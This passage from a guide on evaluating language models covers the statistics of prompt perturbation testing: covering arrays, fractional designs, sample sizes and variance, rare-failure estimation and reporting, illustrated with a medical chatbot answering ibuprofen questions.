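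The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026), six tests cover every pair among ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations. By the paper's formula, ten tests would cover every pair among 68 on-off settings, the size of perturber's catalogue.

Those ten tests would be useless for prompts because the standard construction switches each setting on in half of the tests, so an average prompt would contain 34 perturbations. A program always has some value for each setting, so one test can cover many pairs without any drawback, but each perturbation makes a prompt less readable. Covering arrays therefore suit a few factors whose levels are alternatives, as in the table above, better than a long list of changes that could all apply at once.

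Some levels can't be combined. If the wording column included a list of keywords, such as "ibuprofen max dose", the list would have almost no grammar to turn into Scots. Serra and colleagues point out that forbidden pairs make the smallest array hard to find in general. This is a minor problem for a prompt test, because an array with two or three extra rows works just as well, and free programs such as ACTS and PICT can generate one.

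### Whether the evidence from software carries over

The case for testing pairs rests on studies of faults in ordinary software. According to Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, fault reports from several projects showed that tests of all pairs of settings could detect over 70% of faults, tests of all triples about 90%, and tests of all combinations of six nearly all. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, cites higher figures for medical devices recalled over 15 years, with 97% for pairs, 99% for triples and 100% for combinations of four.

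These figures are for faults that occur every time certain settings are combined. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, and a perturbation usually changes the probability of a mistake by a few percentage points. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warned that, for machine learning in general, testing each combination once may not be enough.

Researchers have begun to try the method on language models. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, changed the order of the answer options in MMLU questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough to show any three options in every relative order. On four subjects, the team compared these six with all the other orders. Using the six, they found 78% to 100% of the questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer changed at least once.

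The study did not compare its six orders with six chosen at random, which might have done as well. In business ethics, the six orders exposed 63 unstable questions, and on 39 of these at least three of the six answers changed. If half of all orders change the answer to a question, six random ones have a 1 in 64 chance of missing it. The team also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers when the same question was repeated in the same order. An exhaustive test has more runs in which this can happen, so some of the questions that the six orders "missed" may have changed by chance.

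Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two earlier studies that deal more directly with wording. One treats each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the levels, and the other varies medical prompts in the same way. This method would suit the ibuprofen question, which had 65,536 versions because it had eight places with four options each. An array covering every pair of options would need at least 16 tests and at most a few dozen.

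Arif and colleagues test whether results for one and two perturbations can predict results for three. Their only language task uses RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They made zero to five edits of each of three kinds (synonyms, typos and contractions), which gives 6³ = 216 combinations. They ran the 91 with at most two kinds of edit, then trained a statistical model on those results to predict the results for the other 125.

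Across this task and four image tasks, the average predicted for a group of combinations was usually within 7 points of the true average. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 points, but that count includes the combinations used for training, so as many as one in six predictions for new combinations could have been off by more than 10 points. The results support the idea that most of the damage comes from single perturbations and pairs. But an error of 10 points is much larger than most of the interactions in the Harvard study, so the method is better for finding risky regions than for measuring an interaction.

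*AutoEvoEval* (2025) seems to point the other way. It reports that two changes in a row often lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. But some of its changes add wrong answer options, which makes the question harder, not just different, so the result is weak evidence about typos and paraphrases.

### Why one run per row is not enough

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong whatever the wording. If a tester runs the nine-row array once on one question, there is a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one row fails. The tester could learn nothing from that failure about the settings in the row. Now suppose that Scots together with a misspelt drug name raises the error rate to 30%. Only test 8 contains that pair, and it still has a 70% chance of passing.

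Running the array on 200 questions takes 1,800 answers and gives each row a usable accuracy, but the cause of a low accuracy can still be unclear. In test 8, the pair always comes with the original wording and lower case, so any of the four settings, or a combination of them, could be responsible. The tester has to change one setting at a time in that row to find out which.

Pairwise coverage also treats all pairs as equally important. The array has one test of Scots with a misspelt drug name and one of standard English in lower case, although the second is far more common in most places. An average over the nine rows therefore doesn't estimate accuracy in use. The tester could weight the rows by a usage profile, but nine rows can't represent 81 combinations with very different frequencies.

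### Fractional designs and regression

A *factorial design* measures effects. The full version runs every combination of the chosen factors, as the Harvard study did. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. It compares the result of combining all three factors with the sum of their separate effects. That comparison alone can't show whether an unexpected loss comes from one pair of factors or requires all three, but the 27 conditions include the pairs needed to find out.

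A *fractional* design runs a carefully chosen part of the combinations. Take five perturbations that can each be on or off: typing errors, Scots, paraphrase, lower case and quotation marks. They have 32 combinations. The tester runs the 16 with an even number of perturbations, of which one has none, ten have two and five have four. A regression then finds the numbers that best fit

accuracy = constant + 5 single effects + 10 pair effects

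There are 16 unknown numbers and 16 measured accuracies. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses the other half of the same design, the combinations with an odd number of switches on, to study five choices in training small language models. For prompts, the even half is more convenient because it includes the base prompt.

Testing perturbations in combination uses every answer to estimate every effect. With 100 questions for each of 16 combinations, the tester has 1,600 answers, 800 with typing errors and 800 without. If the tester divided 1,600 answers among the base prompt and five separate perturbations, each version would get only about 267.

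However, some effects can no longer be separated. In this design, the interaction between typing errors and Scots is mixed with the interaction among paraphrase, lower case and quotation marks. The estimate of the first is sound if the second is negligible, but if both are large and opposite, they can cancel and the tester will detect neither. Prompts with four perturbations are also more likely to lose their meaning, so judges should check those first.

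Designs that test some combinations more often than others also work, but some of their estimates are less precise. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studies a system that looks up documents before it answers. Its 167 configurations are enough to estimate 22 single effects and 28 interactions, but each combination has between one and seven runs.

### Prompt regression

*Prompt Exploration with Prompt Regression* (Feffer, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes PEPR, an early attempt to predict the effects of combining prompt elements from even fewer tests. The elements are instructions in a system prompt, such as telling the model to talk like a pirate. PEPR runs each element alone and then all of them together, so ten elements need 11 prompts. From these it predicts the effects of all 1,023 possible combinations.

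The method works with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. It finds a weight for each element, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the elements' separate log-probabilities matches the log-probability for the full prompt. For a smaller combination, it rescales the weights of the included elements to add up to 1. Suppose three elements have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the first two alone, the weights become 0.625 and 0.375. If their separate log-probabilities are −1 and −3, the prediction is 0.625 × (−1) + 0.375 × (−3) = −1.75.

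The predictions mostly agreed well with the measured results for combinations of two to four elements on Llama 2 chat models. The method assumes that removing one element doesn't change the relative influence of the others, and Feffer and colleagues take this agreement as evidence for the assumption.

PEPR would be a poor choice for typos and dialect. Because it takes a weighted average, it can never predict that two perturbations together do more harm than the worse one alone. That may be reasonable for instructions that pull a model in different directions, but the Harvard study found that combining typos and dialect generally did more damage than either alone. A regression that adds the drops from each perturbation, as in the fractional design, can predict this.

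### Taking whole combinations from the logs

Perturbations are correlated in real users' prompts. Suppose 8% of prompts have typing errors and 5% are in dialect. If the two were unrelated, 0.4% of prompts would have both, but the share could be several times higher if people who write in dialect also tend to type casually on a phone. A tester who draws whole prompts from the logs gets the right combinations in the right proportions without having to estimate the correlations.

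A tester can also use such a sample to measure interactions by removing perturbations from the real prompts. For each logged prompt written in dialect with typing errors, an editor writes three more versions: one with the typing errors corrected, one in standard English with the errors kept, and one with both changes. With the original, these make up the same four conditions as in the Harvard study, but here a real person wrote the most difficult version. Judges should check the new versions like any other variants.

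Logs may not contain rare combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) describes how to calculate the share of pairs or triples that any set of tests covers. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* include a test suite for spacecraft control that covered 94% of pairs and 83% of triples, although its designers had not used covering arrays. The same calculation on a sample of prompts would show which pairs are missing. The tester can then add the missing pairs that matter, such as a misspelt drug name in Scots, and report their results separately from the average.

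The best design depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the model in real use? | Whole prompts from the logs |
| Do two particular perturbations make each other worse? | All four conditions on the same questions |
| Which of about five perturbations, and which pairs, do the most damage? | A fractional design with regression |
| Does any pair of settings make the product fail outright? | A covering array |

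The last question mostly concerns the software around the model. If a chatbot's code cuts off a message whenever it contains both a quotation mark and a line break, the failure happens every time and one run is enough to expose it. Covering arrays were designed to find this kind of fault, and the figures from conventional software are most likely to hold for it. Detecting that a model gives the wrong ibuprofen dose slightly more often in misspelt Scots requires one of the other designs, with many questions in each condition.

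## How many variants to run and where to spend the budget

A random sample of 400 variants measures a model's failure rate equally well whether it comes from a million possible variants or from the 10³¹ versions of a typical film review. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the failure rate and n is the number of variants in the sample. With a failure rate of 10% and 400 variants, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The number of possible variants doesn't appear in the formula. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so here it is about 3 points, and halving it takes four times as many variants.

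This works only if the tester draws variants in proportion to how often people use them. Eight places with four options each gave 65,536 wordings of the ibuprofen question. A tester who picked among them with equal probability would get a precise estimate of accuracy on wordings that hardly anyone uses, because three quarters of the sample would begin with a greeting and three quarters would say "the drug ibuprofen" or something similar.

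### Many prompts or many variants of each

Most tests cover many questions. With 2,000 runs, a tester could try one variant of each of 2,000 questions or ten variants of each of 200. To compare the two plans, the tester can split the variance of the scores into two parts, as Romanou and colleagues did for Brittlebench: the variance between questions (V_item) and the average variance within a question (V_within).

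If the tester draws m variants of a question independently, the question's average score has a variance of V_item + V_within / m, because extra variants average out only the variation within the question. Averaging over n independent questions then divides everything by n:

variance of the mean = V_item / n + V_within / (n × m)

The standard error is the square root of this. With V_item = 0.15 and V_within = 0.05, 2,000 runs give these results:

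| Questions | Variants of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 8.7 points |

For a fixed total of T runs, the variance is (m × V_item + V_within) / T, which is smallest when m is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes that it is best to collect one response per prompt, assuming additional prompts cost nothing.

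That assumption often fails. An expert has to check the correct answer to a new medical question, while a variant can reuse the answer to its base prompt. If a new question costs c_item and each variant costs c_variant to produce, judge and run, the best number of variants per question is

m = √((V_within / V_item) × (c_item / c_variant))

If each question costs $20 and each variant costs $1, the variances above give √(1/3 × 20) ≈ 2.6, so two or three variants per question would be about right.

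Ten variants of one question don't count as ten independent questions. If a tester treated the 2,000 answers about 200 questions as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 1.0 point instead of the correct 2.8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this mistake on real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points once the calculation allowed for the grouping. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, the standard error tripled. If every question has the same number of variants, the tester can avoid the mistake by averaging its variants' scores and calculating the standard error from those averages.

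### When a prompt needs several variants

Measuring a flip rate requires at least two versions of every prompt. So does measuring an accuracy drop precisely, because using the same questions for both versions removes the differences in difficulty between questions. With a flip rate f and a drop d on n questions, the standard error of the drop is √((f − d²) / n). If accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on 1,000 questions and 10% of them flip, the standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 if the two versions were tested on different questions. Miller recommends using the same questions when comparing two models.

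Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the number of variants. If a model fails on a random 5% of the variants of every question, its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy is about 60% with ten variants per question (0.95¹⁰) and 8% with fifty. Two worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of variants per question, drawn in the same way.

Extra variants also help when the questions are fixed. The US standards agency NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the exact questions, V_item drops out of the formula because the tester has all of them. Ten variants of each of 200 questions would then give a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 2.8. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider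 population. A hospital can use the smaller standard error if it has approved a list of 200 questions for its chatbot, but it needs the larger one if patients can ask anything.

Testing more questions doesn't average out the effect of a template that all the prompts share. For example, if a company puts the same instruction before every user's question and that instruction lowers accuracy by two points, the loss remains however many questions are tested. The variance of the mean therefore has another term, V_template / t, where V_template is the variance in accuracy between templates and t is the number of templates tested. If the standard deviation between templates is 2 points, a test with one template estimates average accuracy across templates with a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million questions. Five templates would reduce this part of the error to 0.9 points. A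 company that always uses one template can ignore this term, because it only needs to know the accuracy with that template.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these parts on 200 MMLU questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and everything involving the template made up 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates. These shares of variance are for an average over many questions, so they don't contradict Brittlebench's finding that wording accounts for a large share of the variance in single answers.

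Messing then compared three ways to spend the same budget. The first plan added questions until they ran out, then added templates. The second ran every prompt three times, and its error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the first. The third used one template with no repeats. It stopped improving once it had used all the questions, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the first.

One faulty template can distort such a calculation. Messing left out a fifth template, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Reading a few replies from each template can reveal such faults before one concludes that a model is sensitive to wording.

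### Repeated runs of the same variant

V_within mixes the effect of wording with the randomness of the model. With r runs of each variant, the formula becomes

variance of the mean = V_item / n + V_wording / (n × m) + V_run / (n × m × r)

A repeated run reduces only the last term, while a new prompt reduces all three. Running the same variant twice is the worst use of the budget when the goal is to estimate average accuracy, but repeats help determine whether wording caused a flip.

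The randomness can be considerable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed at least once for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the decision changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the changes at 0 to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the model that judged the replies. Refusals may be less stable than a model's factual answers about ibuprofen, so these rates may not apply to medical questions.

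A tester can separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs by running both versions of a prompt twice. Suppose the model answers the base prompt correctly 90% of the time and the mistyped variant 60% of the time. The two versions then give different results in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of comparisons. Two runs of the base prompt differ 18% of the time and two runs of the variant 48% of the time, so random variation alone accounts for the average of these, 33%. The typing error adds the other 9 percentage points. This excess always equals the squared difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3², so it is zero when wording has no effect. Averaged over many prompts, it shows how much of the flip rate comes from wording.

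Setting the temperature to 0 would be a poor way to reduce the number of repeat runs. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer is anywhere from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. This removes the randomness between runs but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance with one run per question stays the same. The test would also measure a setting that users don't get.

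### ReliableEval

The formulas need variances that a tester doesn't know in advance. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate the required number of versions from a trial with a cheaper model:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. They suggest one percentage point and 10% of the time.
2. Define the permitted changes, such as paraphrased instructions or different spacing.
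3. Run the benchmark in 100 randomly chosen versions on a reference model, and treat the average of the 100 scores as the true average.
4. Draw many subsets of one version, then of two, then of three, and so on. For each subset, record how far its average is from the average of all 100.
5. Stop at the smallest size for which 95% of the subsets are within one point. This is slightly stricter than step 1 requires.
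6. Test the other models on that number of versions.

They apply the same rule to the variance of the scores, because a tester may want to know both the average accuracy and how much it varies between versions.

The number of prompt variants needed on three benchmarks differed between datasets and between models. The number estimated with Llama 3.1 8B was large enough for Llama 3.3 70B, which supports using a small model for the trial that estimates it, though both models come from the same family.

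The method tends to underestimate the number of versions needed when that number is a sizeable fraction of 100, because the subsets come from the same 100 scores as the average they have to match. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the method stops at about 26 versions, but getting within one point of the average over all possible versions takes about 35. It can never return more than 100, since a subset of all 100 matches perfectly.

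Lior and colleagues also treat all meaning-preserving variants as equally likely. To estimate accuracy in actual use, a tester would instead have to draw the versions in steps 3 and 6 from the usage profile.

### PromptEval and the spread between templates

Sometimes the spread of accuracy across templates matters more than the average. A company might want to know how accurate its model is with the worst 5% of the templates its customers write. Running 100 templates on every question would take 100 times as many model calls as running one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates all 100 accuracies with one to four times the calls needed for one template.

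PromptEval borrows a model from school testing, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on ability and on the difficulty of the question. Here each template has a quality and each question has a difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − difficulty))

Suppose template A has a quality of 2 and template B has a quality of 1.5. On an easy question with a difficulty of −1, their probabilities of answering correctly are 95% and 92%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 2, they are 50% and 38%. A few answers from each template are enough to estimate its quality, because other templates' answers already show which questions are hard.

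To keep the runs balanced, the program repeatedly picks one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions. It then fits the model and fills in the missing combinations with their predicted probabilities. A template's estimated accuracy combines its real results with these predictions. The better versions of PromptEval also use features of the template's text, so results from one template also affect the estimates for similar ones.

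PromptEval accurately estimated the median template's performance with 200 runs per MMLU subject, less than 1% of all combinations. Estimates for the best and worst templates needed more runs. PromptEval also works only on a list of templates someone has written, so it can't estimate how wordings missing from the list would perform.

The formula assumes that a worse template lowers the chance of a right answer on every question. In practice, rewording a prompt often makes some answers wrong and others right, as swapping "of" and "off" did. Maia Polo and colleagues still estimate each template's accuracy well, but their predictions would be a poor way to estimate a flip rate. A tester who wants a flip rate still has to run several versions of the same prompts.

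### Trying out a plan on DOVE

A tester can try out a sampling plan on public data before paying for new answers. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 250 million answers to 7,800 multiple-choice questions from five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts varied in the option labels, the separators between options, the option order, the phrasing of the instruction and whether worked examples were included, giving 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 combinations for each question. Generating the answers took about 5,000 GPU hours, worth over $25,000 at cloud prices.

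Because the results for nearly all the combinations are available, a tester can draw 50 of them at random, average them, and see how far that average is from the full result. Repeating this a thousand times takes almost no compute and shows whether the standard error formula holds for a given plan.

DOVE also shows that one variant is enough for some questions, because they are answered correctly in every version or incorrectly in every version. Questions answered correctly half the time have the most variance. But DOVE is a poor guide to how much users' wording matters, because its results may partly reflect the order of the answer options, and people who ask about ibuprofen don't supply a list of options. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%, and a bias toward a particular position might explain much of that range, since some versions put the correct option first.

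### Dividing the runs among groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a sample among groups that differ in variability. For the most precise overall average, each group should get runs in proportion to

share of use × standard deviation of its scores

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest at 50% accuracy and zero at 0% or 100%. Here is a division of 2,000 runs with invented figures:

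| Group of prompts | Share of use | Accuracy | Runs by share alone | Runs by Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typing errors | 80% | 98% | 1,600 | 1,234 |
| Errors in other words | 15% | 90% | 300 | 496 |
| Misspelt drug name | 5% | 60% | 100 | 270 |

Neyman's rule lowers the variance of the overall average by 20%, as if the tester had run 2,500 prompts instead of 2,000. As before, the average has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of use. The gain is often smaller. If 95% of prompts are in standard English with 90% accuracy and 5% are in Scots with 70% accuracy, the rule lowers the variance by about 1%. The rule also reduces only the variance of the overall average, so small groups still need a minimum number of prompts each.

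Neyman's formula improves the precision of an average but, unlike the ranking rule for perturbations, does not include harm. A tester who worries about dangerous answers in one group should add runs there, even if the formula would assign fewer.

The same idea can help decide how many variants to run for each question. *Position* (2025) proposes running a few variants of every question, measuring how much the scores vary, and giving the rest of the budget to the questions that vary most. A small pilot can be misleading, though. Suppose the model gets a question right 90% of the time and the pilot has two runs. There is an 81% chance that both are right, in which case the measured variation is zero and the question gets no more runs and counts as 100% accurate. If the tester adds eight runs only when the first two results differ, and pools all of the question's answers, the estimated accuracy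 would average 95.8% over many repeats of this procedure, instead of 90%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this error by giving every question at least one new run after the pilot and fixing in advance how much the pilot counts in the final average. They also use the results for all the questions to estimate how variable each one is, so two right answers don't produce an estimate of zero. With 8 to 64 runs per question, their method lowered the variance by 13% to 34% on average compared with giving every question the same number of runs. Perfect knowledge of the variances would have lowered it by about 60%. They studied repeated runs of identical prompts on a fixed benchmark, but the arithmetic is the same for randomly drawn variants.

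### When no failures turn up

Suppose that a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about doses and never recommends a dangerous amount. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. At a tenth of a cent each, those runs would cost $300, so grading them is the harder part.

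An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, which people could read in a few days. Missed failures are more serious, because the upper limit doubles if the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers.

The runs also have to be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers to the same safety prompts as independent trials, but warns that shared server conditions could make the resulting intervals too narrow. Reusing base prompts can distort the estimate much more. Suppose a test runs 100 variants of each of ten questions, each about a different drug, and finds no failures. If failures depend on the drug and not the wording, the test has sampled ten cases instead of 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

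Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more runs than ruling it out. Estimating a rate p with a standard error s takes about p / s² runs. For a rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error a tenth as large, that is ten million runs, which cost $10,000.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, a tester can run more of those prompts and correct for it afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. Each failure gets a weight:

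weight = probability of the prompt in real use / probability of the prompt in the test

Suppose that 5% of real prompts misspell the drug name and the tester raises this to 50% in the test set. A failure on a misspelt name has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and a failure on any other prompt has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. If 1,000 runs produce 20 failures with misspelt names and one with a correctly spelt name, the estimated failure rate is (20 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 0.39%. A simple count gives 2.1%.

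In this example, the tester already suspected the drug name. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a procedure called the cross-entropy method to find the risky prompts automatically. They tested three small models on school maths problems with variable names and numbers:

1. Describe each prompt as a template with slots, such as a person's name or a number of balls. There were about 100,000 versions of each template.
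2. Start with equal probabilities for all the values in a slot.
3. Draw a batch of prompts, run them, and keep the ones on which the model fails.
4. For each slot, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, using the weights above so that values the test already favours don't count too much.
5. Move the slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave them alone.
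6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
7. Mix the final probabilities with the original ones, for instance 90% to 10%. In that case no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate.
8. Draw the final sample, add up the weights of its failures and divide by the number of prompts.

If one of ten values caused every failure, its share of the prompts would rise from 10% to 69% in ten rounds. Failures were nearly as concentrated for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one template, about 82% of its failures came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

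The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but most were much smaller. Over the 17 combinations of model and template with the most answers per prompt and a 90-to-10 mix, the median was about 4.6, and in one case there was no saving.

These figures also depend on voting. Kim and colleagues ran each prompt up to 24 times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied, which filters out occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones. The saving for Gemini was 156 with 16 answers per prompt, but only 1.06 with four answers on the same template. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen gets a single answer, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well with single answers.

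The method's usefulness for rewording is an inference. New names and numbers make a new problem, often with a new answer, so these prompts aren't meaning-preserving variants of one another. Failures caused by wording may also be concentrated, for example in one misspelling that resembles another drug's name. But if many of these failures come from near-ties between two answers, they could be scattered over thousands of wordings, and the procedure would save little.

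A tester could try it by using the covering array's columns (spelling, dialect, wording and layout) as slots. The starting probabilities should come from the usage profile and must be accurate for whole combinations. If misspelt Scots makes up 2% of real prompts but only 0.4% of the profile, every failure on such a prompt will count for a fifth of what it should.

### A stopping rule

The simplest safe rule is to decide on the number of runs before seeing the main results:

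1. Write down the largest acceptable margin of error for each result, the minimum number of prompts for each group, and the highest tolerable rate of dangerous answers.
2. Run a pilot of about 100 base prompts, with two variants of each and two runs of each variant. Use it to estimate the variances and to catch faulty templates.
3. Calculate the number of runs that each target requires.
4. Run that number and stop. If the money runs out earlier, report the wider margin.

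The rule for when to stop testing should never depend on whether the result looks good. A tester who checks five times for a significant accuracy drop, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of finding a drop that doesn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

For the medical chatbot, the plan might look like this:

| Purpose | Runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in use | 1,600 prompts from the logs, once each | 1.5 points either way at 90% accuracy |
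| Effect of typing errors | 1,600 mistyped prompts and their corrected versions, once each | 1.5 points either way if 10% flip |
| Flips caused by randomness | 400 of those pairs again | A rough estimate |
| Accuracy for Scots speakers | 400 prompts in Scots | 4 points either way at 80% accuracy |
| Dangerous doses | 30,000 different questions about doses | Below one in 10,000 if none occur |

That is 36,000 runs, or about $36 at the price assumed earlier. Collecting prompts in Scots and having people check variants and flagged answers would cost far more, so a tester should look for savings there first.

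### What to report

Readers can't interpret a margin of error unless they know which sources of variation it includes. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, publishes intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. On its leaderboard, these intervals overlap for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to its tools, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

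The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to state what they want to measure before they start, to check automatic grading against human judgements, and to record each change to the procedure, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. Miller also recommends reporting every score with its standard error, the number of questions, and the number of independent groups the questions belong to.

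A report on the medical chatbot could include these entries, again with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy on all questions about medicines, in the proportions found in the March logs |
| Model | Exact version, date, system prompt and temperature |
| Sample | 1,600 base prompts, one variant of each, one run per variant |
| Variants | Real prompts from the logs; typing errors corrected by hand |
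| Preservation rate | 96% of 200 judged pairs, with a kappa of 0.7 |
| Average accuracy | 89.8%, standard error 0.8 points |
| Accuracy by group | Scots: 81%, from 400 prompts by 350 people |
| Effect of typing errors | Drop of 1.6 points, margin 1.5 |
| Flip rate | 10% between versions, 6% between runs of the same version |
| Dangerous doses | None in 30,000 runs, so probably below one in 10,000 |
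| Grading | Automatic, with people checking 300 answers and every flagged dose |
| Changes after the pilot | One template removed because replies were cut off |

If privacy rules allow it, the tester should also publish every prompt with its answer and its group, so that other companies can weight the results by their own usage profiles.
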